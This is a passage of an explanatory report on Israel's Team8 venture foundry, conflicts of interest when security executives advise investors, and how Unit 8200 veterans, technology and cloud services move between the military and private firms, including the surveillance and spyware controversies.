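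Asking executives about their worst problems may also lead rival funds to the same ideas. Calcalist reports that the same CISO often advises several funds, and that almost every prominent Israeli security startup has a near-identical counterpart with a different backer. Team8's Talon competed directly with Island, which the venture fund Cyberstarts backed. Team8's Dig was one of at least five startups, most of them Israeli, founded around 2021 to protect data in the cloud. Overlapping advisers may explain only part of this, since founders and investors also read the same news and copy each other.

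Team8 doesn't say in its descriptions of the foundry what share of each company it takes, and there seems to be no public figure for its usual stake. The share matters to founders because Team8 can own part of the company both as a co-founder and as the seed investor. As a hypothetical example, suppose Team8 took a quarter of the company at the start and then bought 20% in the seed round. It would own 40% and the founders 60%, compared with the 80% they would have kept by raising the same seed money elsewhere. Team8's help would have to make the company worth a third more for the founders to break even. The deal could easily be worthwhile for a founder with no customers but not for one who already has a few.

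### Orchid Security

Ozer uses Orchid Security, which sells software for managing access to a company's applications, to show how the foundry works. Orchid began when Team8's research and Village conversations suggested that large companies had trouble with identity, meaning control over who can log in to which applications and what they can do there. The first thesis dealt with two familiar complaints, that employees have more access than they need and that the manual reviews meant to catch this are slow.

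Around this time Team8 began working with Roy Katmor, a possible founder. Katmor had co-founded and run enSilo, a security company that Fortinet bought, and had known Team8's founders for over a decade. So Orchid had a likely chief executive before Milestone 0, although the method doesn't require one that early.

In the validation calls, executives agreed that excessive access was a problem. But as the calls accumulated, the team came to think it was a symptom of a larger one. Big companies run many applications, add new ones all the time, and have to connect each one to their central access system. This can take several years and cost millions of dollars, and it may still fail. Team8 made this the new problem statement.

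After dozens of calls, the team reached Milestone 0 confident about the problem but not the solution. It did not know whether software could automatically examine an application and then bring it under the access system's control. The difficulty seemed serious enough that Team8 considered starting over.

The answer came from a lunch conversation between Katmor and Steve Sparkes, then the CISO of Scotiabank, a large Canadian bank, at the annual summit for CISOs in the Village. They thought of combining observability tools, which watch a running application from the outside, with large language models that could interpret what the tools found. Software could then work out how an application handled access and add the missing connections, without the participation of the application's owners or the unwritten knowledge of the staff who had built it. Sparkes describes the result as a design partnership.

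The case is good evidence that talking to buyers can improve the choice of problem, since Team8 would otherwise have built a product for the milder complaint. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the method, because the formal process had stalled and a chance conversation revived it, although Team8 did organise the event where it happened. Katmor had already built and sold a security company, and might have found a good idea and a willing bank without any help. Ozer picked the case because it worked out, and gives no figures for Orchid's sales. Unit 8200 plays no part in Ozer's account, which suggests that the foundry depends less on alumni than Team8's origins might imply.

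### Team8 Capital and the record so far

Since 2020, despite Zafrir's early remark, Team8 has also invested in startups that other people founded. Its investment arm, Team8 Capital, invests in seed rounds and in Series A, the round that usually follows. The investment and company-building sides share Team8's researchers, sales staff and Village. But according to Team8's *Venture Capital*, the investment process begins with a review of an existing product, team and market, and Team8 joins as an investor instead of a co-founder. Sarit Firon and Liran Grinberg lead the investment side. Team8's *Venture Creation* lists Assaf Mischari and Ronen Assia among the managing partners who build companies.

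Judging the method requires separating the companies Team8 built from those it only invested in, but press reports often credit both to Team8 without distinguishing them. By December 2025 the foundry had built 27 companies in security, software infrastructure, financial technology and digital health, or about two and a half a year, well above the original plan of one. Globes counted 65 companies in the whole portfolio in August 2026. If that includes everything the foundry has built, Team8 invested in the other 38 or so but did not build them.

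Two of the foundry's best-known sales are those of Sygnia and Gem Security. Temasek bought Sygnia, which investigates and cleans up after cyberattacks, in 2018 for a reported $250 million. Temasek was already an investor in Team8, so it probably knew Sygnia unusually well. Wiz bought Gem Security, which detects attacks on cloud systems, in 2024 for a reported $350 million. Calcalist also lists the sales of Talon and Dig to the American security company Palo Alto Networks, but doesn't say whether Team8 built the two companies or only invested in them.

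Koi Security is part of Team8 Capital's investment record. Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy it in February 2026 for about $400 million, before Team8 had finished raising the fund that held the investment. Team8 did not disclose how much it invested, what share it owned or what it earned, so the return can't be worked out from the sale price alone. A 20% stake would have brought in about $80 million, and a 5% stake about $20 million.

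Team8's overall record has the same problem. Ozer counts the companies Team8 has built but not how many closed or sold for less than investors had put in, so 27 companies could mean a high success rate or an ordinary one. There also seems to be no independent public evidence of returns on either side of the business. Team8's portfolio companies have raised about $1 billion from other investors, according to Globes, $762 million of it in the year to August 2026. Outside investors are willing to back them, but the timing suggests that the recent enthusiasm for AI had a lot to do with it.

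In August 2026 Team8 announced that it had raised $365 million. Of this, $265 million went to Team8 Capital's third fund, up from $235 million for the second, and the rest was for further investment in companies it already backed. Team8 was then managing nearly $2 billion across eight funds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Team8 raises $365m. fund for Israeli AI, cybersecurity start-ups*. Its investors include Walmart, Cisco, AT&T, SoftBank and Temasek, but Team8 did not say which of them contributed to the new round.

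The new fund is for companies that build their products around AI from the start. Team8 expects businesses to need a lot of supporting software as they adopt AI agents, particularly for security, identity and data. It surveyed 111 security leaders at its latest CISO summit, and 97% said their organisations had begun to adopt agents. They rated their confidence in securing AI at 2.32 out of five. Executives who attend a security investor's summit may be more worried than most, but they are also Team8's intended customers. After a similar survey in 2023, Gilburd told SecurityWeek that the next one or two companies Team8 built would come mainly from the results.

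Firon told The Jerusalem Post that developing breakthrough technology had never been easier, but building a lasting company had never been harder. If he is right, knowing which problem to solve and whom to sell to should become more valuable relative to engineering skill, which would favour the foundry. However, easier development also makes it easier for founders to test an idea by building it, without making 50 phone calls first, and for competitors to copy whatever works.

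In November 2026 Team8 launched a second executive network, Infra Village, at the New York Stock Exchange. It connects chief information officers, chief technology officers and other senior technology executives with founders building the systems that companies need to run AI. Team8 plans to combine the network with new startups of its own and further investments in the field, according to Cedar News' *Israeli venture capital firm Team8 expands into AI infrastructure with new initiative* (2026). This extends the foundry's approach from buyers of security products to the people who buy most of a company's other technology.

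### When advisers are also buyers

Team8 openly says that its advisers may become customers. It promises founders "Potential buyers, in the room with you", and says Village discussions "often lead to end customers". This is useful for a startup, but it creates a possible conflict of interest. A CISO is supposed to choose the best product for their employer, which may be harder after helping to design one of the candidates. The conflict is worse if the CISO also stands to make money from the choice.

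The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns Cyberstarts, a rival fund that Gili Ra'anan, an 8200 alumnus, founded in 2018. Cyberstarts backed Wiz and often invests in teams that have just left Units 8200 and 81. Through a programme called Sunrise, CISOs told these teams what problems they needed solved and commented on the teams' ideas. The CISOs took part with their employers' approval, according to Fortune (2024). In return, they could earn points that gave them a small share of the fund's profits.

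Calcalist saw a spreadsheet listing 82 CISOs with their points, shares and the money they had received. Payments went to their personal bank accounts and were usually tens of thousands of dollars each time the fund sold something. The letters Calcalist saw promised no reward for buying products from Cyberstarts companies, but the recipients who spoke to the newspaper said there was an unwritten understanding that purchases counted. A former executive at a large American financial institution recalled that almost all the new suppliers one CISO had brought in were Cyberstarts companies.

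Ra'anan replied that no CISO had ever been paid for buying a product. The CISOs together received 4% of the success fee, which is the part of the profits that the fund's managers keep. Each CISO's share depended on how much time they spent advising, and applied to the whole fund rather than to a particular company. Ra'anan agreed that some advisers bought from Cyberstarts companies, but said this was because the companies had listened to customers and built what they needed. Cyberstarts also asked advisers to tell their employers about the arrangement.

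Suppose a CISO's purchase raises a startup's value by $10 million, and the fund owns a fifth of the startup. The fund gains $2 million. A 25% success fee on that gain is $500,000, and the CISOs' 4% share of the fee is $20,000, or about $240 each if divided equally among 82 people. If Ra'anan's description is complete, the profit share gave a CISO very little reason to buy any one product. If purchases also earned points, as the recipients said, the incentive could have been much larger. Regular payments could also make a CISO feel loyal to the fund, even if they weren't tied to a particular purchase.

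Two weeks after Calcalist's report, Ra'anan wrote to 75 CISOs to suspend the payments, blaming "cynical allegations". By October 2024 Cyberstarts had removed about a third of the programme's executives from its website, according to Calcalist's *Gili Raanan's Sunrise payments model suspended as CISOs question ethics*. Forbes had by then seen documents suggesting that some CISOs may have received up to $250,000. The property firm JLL and the drug maker Takeda, whose security chiefs had taken part, denied that Cyberstarts had rewarded those executives for purchases.

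According to Calcalist, Team8 does not pay its CISOs and relies instead on professional relationships and expensive dinners, so the findings about Cyberstarts don't apply to Team8. Another Israeli fund, YL, gives advisers a small share of profits but requires them to stay out of their employers' decisions on whose product to buy. Calcalist mentions no such rule at Team8. The rule is less necessary without payments, but it would still help, since a CISO can favour a product out of friendship or because they helped to invent it.

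Team8 calls its strategic investors "shared owners in our companies", so a corporation that buys from a Team8 startup may also profit if the startup does well. This is less troubling than paying a CISO personally, because the gain goes to the same organisation that pays for the product. But it makes the startup's early sales harder to interpret. A contract with a company unconnected to Team8 is much better evidence of demand than one with an investor or design partner, which shows that the product is useful to someone who helped create it.

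## What passes between the unit and private firms, and the ethical dispute

A company that hires a Unit 8200 veteran gets a trained person, and sometimes an idea that the person first worked on during their service. Companies seem to rarely get the unit's own technology, although secrecy makes this hard to check.

### What leaves the unit

Private firms get mostly people and general skills from the unit. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) reports that Amazon signed an agreement in November 2026 to buy Decart for $7.5 billion or more. Many of Decart's engineers come from Unit 8200 and similar units, and specialise in programming close to the hardware and in tuning software for AI chips. Shahaf and Lior (2026), in *וואו" של מאסק ו-7.5 מיליארד מאמזון* ("Musk's 'wow' and 7.5 billion from Amazon"), list this workforce among the things that attracted bidders. The three founders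 must stay at Amazon for five years to receive the full price, and most of their money comes in the later years, which suggests that Amazon wanted the people as well as the software.

The task app Any.do is an older example of a specific idea moving from military intelligence to a private firm. MIT Technology Review's *Israel's Military-Entrepreneurial Complex Owns Big Data* (2013) reports that about six people started the company in a Tel Aviv basement around 2011. Most of them had served together in one military intelligence unit, which the article does not name, where they worked on algorithms that looked for patterns in intercepted signals to predict what an enemy would do. Any.do applied much the same idea to consumers. Its chief executive, Omer Perchik, said the team's main expertise was extracting intent from messages, and that the app would extract a user's intent from a to-do list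 and help carry out the task.

The article gives no sign that Any.do took code or data from the army. Guessing what people mean from what they write is also a general idea, and many programmers who never served in intelligence have had it. The unit probably contributed years of practice on an unusually large amount of data.

The same article describes a clearer case of technology moving from the military to a private firm, though not from Unit 8200. Given Imaging based a swallowable camera and its power pack on equipment in the nose of a military drone. A device like that is easier to trace than software because an outsider can compare the two objects. If a veteran rewrote one of the unit's programs from memory, hardly anyone outside the unit could recognise it.

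### What the law covers

At least three laws apply to what former Israeli soldiers do with their skills, but they mostly cover secrets, inventions and exports, not the skills themselves. Global Anticorruption Blog's *How Regulatory Gaps in National Security Create Corruption* therefore goes too far in claiming that the Israeli government does not regulate how former soldiers use their skills.

Under section 117 of Israel's Penal Law of 1977, a public servant who passes on official information without authority faces up to three years in prison, and the offence still applies after the person has left. Section 113 sets a maximum of 15 years for passing on information that state security requires to be kept secret. A veteran therefore can't tell an employer which systems the unit has broken into or how, but can use the judgement gained from that work, such as a sense of which parts of a network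 people usually forget to protect. The boundary between a secret method and an experienced person's intuition is vague, and a company has little reason to work out where it lies.

Under section 132 of the Patents Law of 1967, an invention that someone makes during and because of their service belongs to the employer, unless the two agreed otherwise or the employer gives up its claim. Both conditions must hold, so an invention that a veteran makes a month after discharge belongs to the veteran, even if the service inspired it. The state would also find it awkward to enforce a claim, because it might have to describe classified work to prove the invention began there. Section 98 restricts Israelis from applying for foreign patents on inventions of military value without the defence minister's permission.

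The Defence Export Control Law of 2007 requires licences to market and export defence equipment, know-how and services. It can cover the sale of phone-hacking software to a foreign police force, but generally not the sale of ordinary business software. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it sells and to whom, not on its founder's military record.

The dispute also covers what soldiers may do in business while still serving. Orian Leitersdorf, Decart's youngest founder, left the army only in 2026. After the Amazon sale, Globes asked whether soldiers who join ventures during their service should face special conditions, and whether the state deserves a share of the proceeds. The state already expects about 5.5 billion shekels in tax from the deal if the founders take everything in cash.

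A second case involves an officer whom Globes calls Lieutenant Colonel D. The army sponsored D.'s studies at Stanford about four years ago, and while there D. co-founded Netz-Gaia Capital, a venture fund that invested in Decart. D. then returned to a technological unit and the shares in the fund were frozen, according to Globes' *Paragon founder set to launch new cyber startup* (2026). An officer can't trade frozen shares but may still profit later if the companies do well. This creates a possible conflict of interest whenever such an officer helps choose suppliers or hears about the army's future needs, though there is no public evidence that D. did anything improper.

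### What comes back

Reserve duty brings industry knowledge into the unit. In March 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model for Arabic and training it on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Commercial models handled formal written Arabic well but struggled with the spoken dialects that matter for surveillance. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former intelligence technologist, told a public conference in 2024 that the team tried to collect "all the data the state of Israel has ever had in Arabic". The unit lacked people who could train such a model, so after October 2023 it drew on reservists from large American technology companies.

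The New York Times gave a similar account in April 2025, reporting that soldiers in the unit worked with reservists employed at Google, Microsoft and Meta on several AI projects, including an Arabic chatbot for analysts. The chatbot made mistakes, and sometimes returned pictures of pipes when an analyst wanted guns. Google replied that the work its employees did as reservists had no connection with the company. That may be true of who gave the orders, but the reservists had learned their trade at those companies. Google could have kept their skills from the unit only by refusing to employ Israelis of reserve age.

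Startups also sell to the military. In *Is Israel the "Start-Up Nation" Because of Its Unique Security Situation?*, Reuven (2023) argues that reservists can see what the army lacks and then build it, often as a product tailored to one operational need. He writes that a significant portion of the technology developed by veterans of such units flows back to defence, but gives no figure. There is better support for his larger point that armies increasingly adapt commercial technology, because private investment in startups worldwide now exceeds spending on defence research. Given this shift, Unit 8200 may now take in more technology than it gives out.

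This return flow matters more to the people under surveillance than any consumer app. Eran Toch, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, told The Washington Post for *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (2026) that military AI systems had let Israel draw up target lists faster and on a larger scale than had been possible before. Lists produced faster can include more mistakes if the people checking them don't get more time.

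### The Microsoft case

The unit's use of Microsoft's cloud storage is the best-documented example of its reliance on a private firm. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. The unit wanted far more storage than its own servers could provide. From 2022 it kept a huge archive of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to a joint investigation that the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 6 August 2025.

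The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with company and intelligence sources. The intelligence sources described an internal slogan, "a million calls an hour", and said officers had used the archive to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Before the archive existed, the unit had mostly recorded the calls of people it already suspected. Recording almost everyone let an officer choose a person and listen to their calls from weeks earlier.

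Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting only briefly and that the company had not known what data the unit would store. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people, although the company admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

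On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by a unit of the defence ministry. Smith wrote, "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

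The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the customer's files. The findings therefore support the report on storage and services better than the claims about air strikes. The withdrawal also came late, as the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. A supplier's terms of service can make surveillance more expensive and embarrassing, but they can do little more if another supplier will take the customer.

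### Yossi Sariel, Decart and Alma Labs

Sariel commanded Unit 8200 from early 2021 until December 2024, including on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. In his resignation letter, quoted in CTech's *Former Unit 8200 commander Yossi Sariel joins AI unicorn Decart*, he took full responsibility for the unit's failure and apologised. In February 2026 Decart confirmed that he had joined its management. When Amazon agreed to buy the company, Globes reported that he was among roughly 100 employees due to share $450 million. His individual share is not public.

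He had also started his own company, Alma Labs, which was registered on 3 February 2026, before his position at Decart became known, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Командир подразделения 8200 на 7 октября 2023 года основал новый ИИ-стартап* (2026) ("Commander of Unit 8200 on 7 October 2023 founded a new AI startup"). Sariel and his partner, Uri David Alter, each own 48.2%. The company makes AI teaching platforms for middle schools and training tools for teachers, and was marketing them to schools and municipalities for the 2026–27 school year. Weissberg (2026) first reported the story in *מפקד 8200 לשעבר הקים סטארט-אפ חדש, ובונה על חוזים ממשלתיים* ("Former 8200 commander founds a new startup and is counting on government contracts"). Sources said that Alma Labs was already talking to several government offices and might become an exclusive supplier in some areas. The company did not respond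 to a request for comment, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026).

Israel has a cooling-off law, the Public Service (Restrictions after Retirement) Law of 1969, which also covers career officers. Broadly, for one year it restricts former officials from representing private parties before their old workplace and from working for anyone whose requests to the state they used to rule on. Officials can apply for an exemption. There seems to be no public record of whether Sariel needed or requested one.

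Sariel gave up command more than a year before founding Alma Labs, but The Yeshiva World reports that the company was registered shortly after he retired from the army. If the law's one-year period starts at retirement, some of the talks with government offices probably fell within it. The law may still not cover them, since an intelligence commander does not decide what software schools buy. Decart is closer to the problem the law is meant to prevent, because its founders served under Sariel and registered the company while he was still in command. His later job would deserve a close look if the unit bought anything from Decart during that time, but no public evidence shows that it did.

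Many Israelis object to Sariel's new career for a different reason: he prospered after a disaster for which he accepted the blame. A cooling-off period can't do much about that objection. Publishing any exemption and putting the Alma Labs contracts out to open tender would at least show whether his rank had helped.

### Private profit from surveillance

Sariel is the fourth commander in a row to go into the technology business, after Nadav Zafrir of Team8, Ehud Schneorson of the spyware company Paragon and Asaf Kochan of Sentra. Critics object that these careers, and those of thousands of more junior alumni, depend partly on skills practised on Palestinians, who did not consent and receive none of the money.

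The strongest testimony about the surveillance comes from the unit's own reservists. In September 2014, 43 of them published a letter to the prime minister and the heads of the army, refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians. They said that the unit collected information on people with no connection to violence, including their sexual orientation, illnesses and money troubles, which Israel could use to pressure them into becoming informers. They did not refuse intelligence work in general.

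The army answered that it had no record of the alleged violations and questioned why the signatories had gone to the press before their commanders. It also said the unit trained its soldiers in ethics. It later removed the signatories from reserve duty. Hundreds of other members signed a letter against them, according to StrategyPage's *Unit 8200 Gets Some Unwanted Publicity* (2014), which adds that most of the 43 had never worked on such operations or no longer did. StrategyPage offers no evidence for this and is openly hostile to the signatories. But it agrees with the letter's central claim, describing bribery, blackmail and extortion as Israel's usual ways of recruiting informers and saying these were no secret. The disagreement is about whether preventing attacks justifies the methods.

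The letter did not mention startups, so criticism of veterans for profiting from their surveillance work needs a separate argument. The best reply to that criticism is that most veterans were conscripts who did not choose their targets, and that many now sell products that protect people. Sentra, for example, sells data-security software, and an American bank's venture arm led its latest funding round. All Israel News cited an estimate that at least five security companies founded by alumni and traded in the United States were together worth around $160 billion. These companies also employ people and pay tax. A fall in successful cyberattacks on hospitals and banks would be better evidence of public benefit than stock-market value.

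None of this compensates people whose calls the unit recorded, but punishing the companies would not help them much either. If the surveillance is wrong, it would be just as wrong if no veteran ever joined a private firm, and the remedy is to restrict what the unit collects and let soldiers refuse such work. If it is justified, a veteran who later earns a living from the skills learned there is in much the same position as an army surgeon who goes into private practice.

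### Spyware

The case against the companies is much stronger when the product is intrusive. NSO Group's Pegasus can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. Its customers have used it against journalists, activists and politicians in many countries, and the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2021. NSO's connection to Unit 8200 is mainly through its engineers, many of whom served there. Its best-known founder, Shalev Hulio, served in a search-and-rescue unit, though people often call NSO an 8200 startup.

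Schneorson, who commanded the unit when the 43 reservists published their letter, founded Paragon with former prime minister Ehud Barak, chief executive Idan Nurick and others. They promised a more careful alternative to NSO that would sell only to democracies. They sold the company to the American investment firm AE for $900 million, and AE now plans to list it together with another company at a valuation of $1.25 billion, Globes reported in September 2026.

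In January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 users, including journalists and activists, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. Several of the users were Italian. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee later confirmed that the security services had used the spyware on migrant-rescue activists. The committee considered this use lawful, and found no evidence that the services had used the spyware on the journalist Francesco Cancellato. Paragon ended its Italian contracts and said the government had turned down its offer to help find out what had happened to Cancellato.

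Spyware makers reply that police and intelligence services need some way into the encrypted phones of terrorists and organised criminals, and that they sell only to governments. The need is real, but the Italian case shows that choosing democratic customers isn't enough, because democratic governments also have reasons to watch people who embarrass them.

This objection is about how the product is used and how weakly it is regulated. It would apply equally to a spyware company whose founders had never served, so questioning founders about their military past would not address it. Export licences could require each buyer to keep records that an independent body can inspect, and could end if the buyer misuses the tool. Israel can tighten the rules. In November 2021, after the Pegasus scandal, it reportedly cut the list of countries to which companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, and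 it could presumably have done so earlier.

### Staff losses and the failure of 7 October

Other critics worry about the unit more than about its targets. They argue that startups take its best people, and that officers who hope for a technology career neglect less marketable work.

The first claim holds mainly for the experienced officers and specialists whom the army would like to keep. Most soldiers leave because their term of service ends, and would do so even if Israel had no startups. Investors were willing to value Nurick's next company at hundreds of millions of dollars before it existed, and Lieutenant Colonel D., who they hoped would join it, had many job offers while still on pre-discharge leave. Army salaries cannot compete with these offers. But the prospect of such a career also attracts strong recruits, some of whom sign on for longer, and reserve duty brings back some of the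 lost expertise. Figures on how many officers the unit tried and failed to keep would help settle the matter, but the army does not publish them.

The second claim became much more serious after 7 October. CTech and NEWSru.co.il both report criticism that the unit relied too much on technology, and NEWSru.co.il adds that Sariel had a reputation for deepening this reliance. The New York Times reported that the unit had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. The newspaper also reported that in July 2023 an analyst in the unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a known plan for invading Israel, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

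These reports suggest that the unit undervalued some old-fashioned work, but the analyst's warning shows that it still had people who could do it. Sariel similarly wrote in his resignation letter that the unit had information about Hamas's plans but could not break free of its assumptions. Changing the number of engineers would not have fixed that. There is no public evidence that any officer favoured technology to help a later career. The incentive is still plausible, because an officer who builds an AI system can describe it to investors in general terms, while years spent learning how Hamas commanders talk are worth very little outside intelligence. Better pay and promotion for analysts and Arabic specialists would reduce that difference without restricting what anyone does after leaving.
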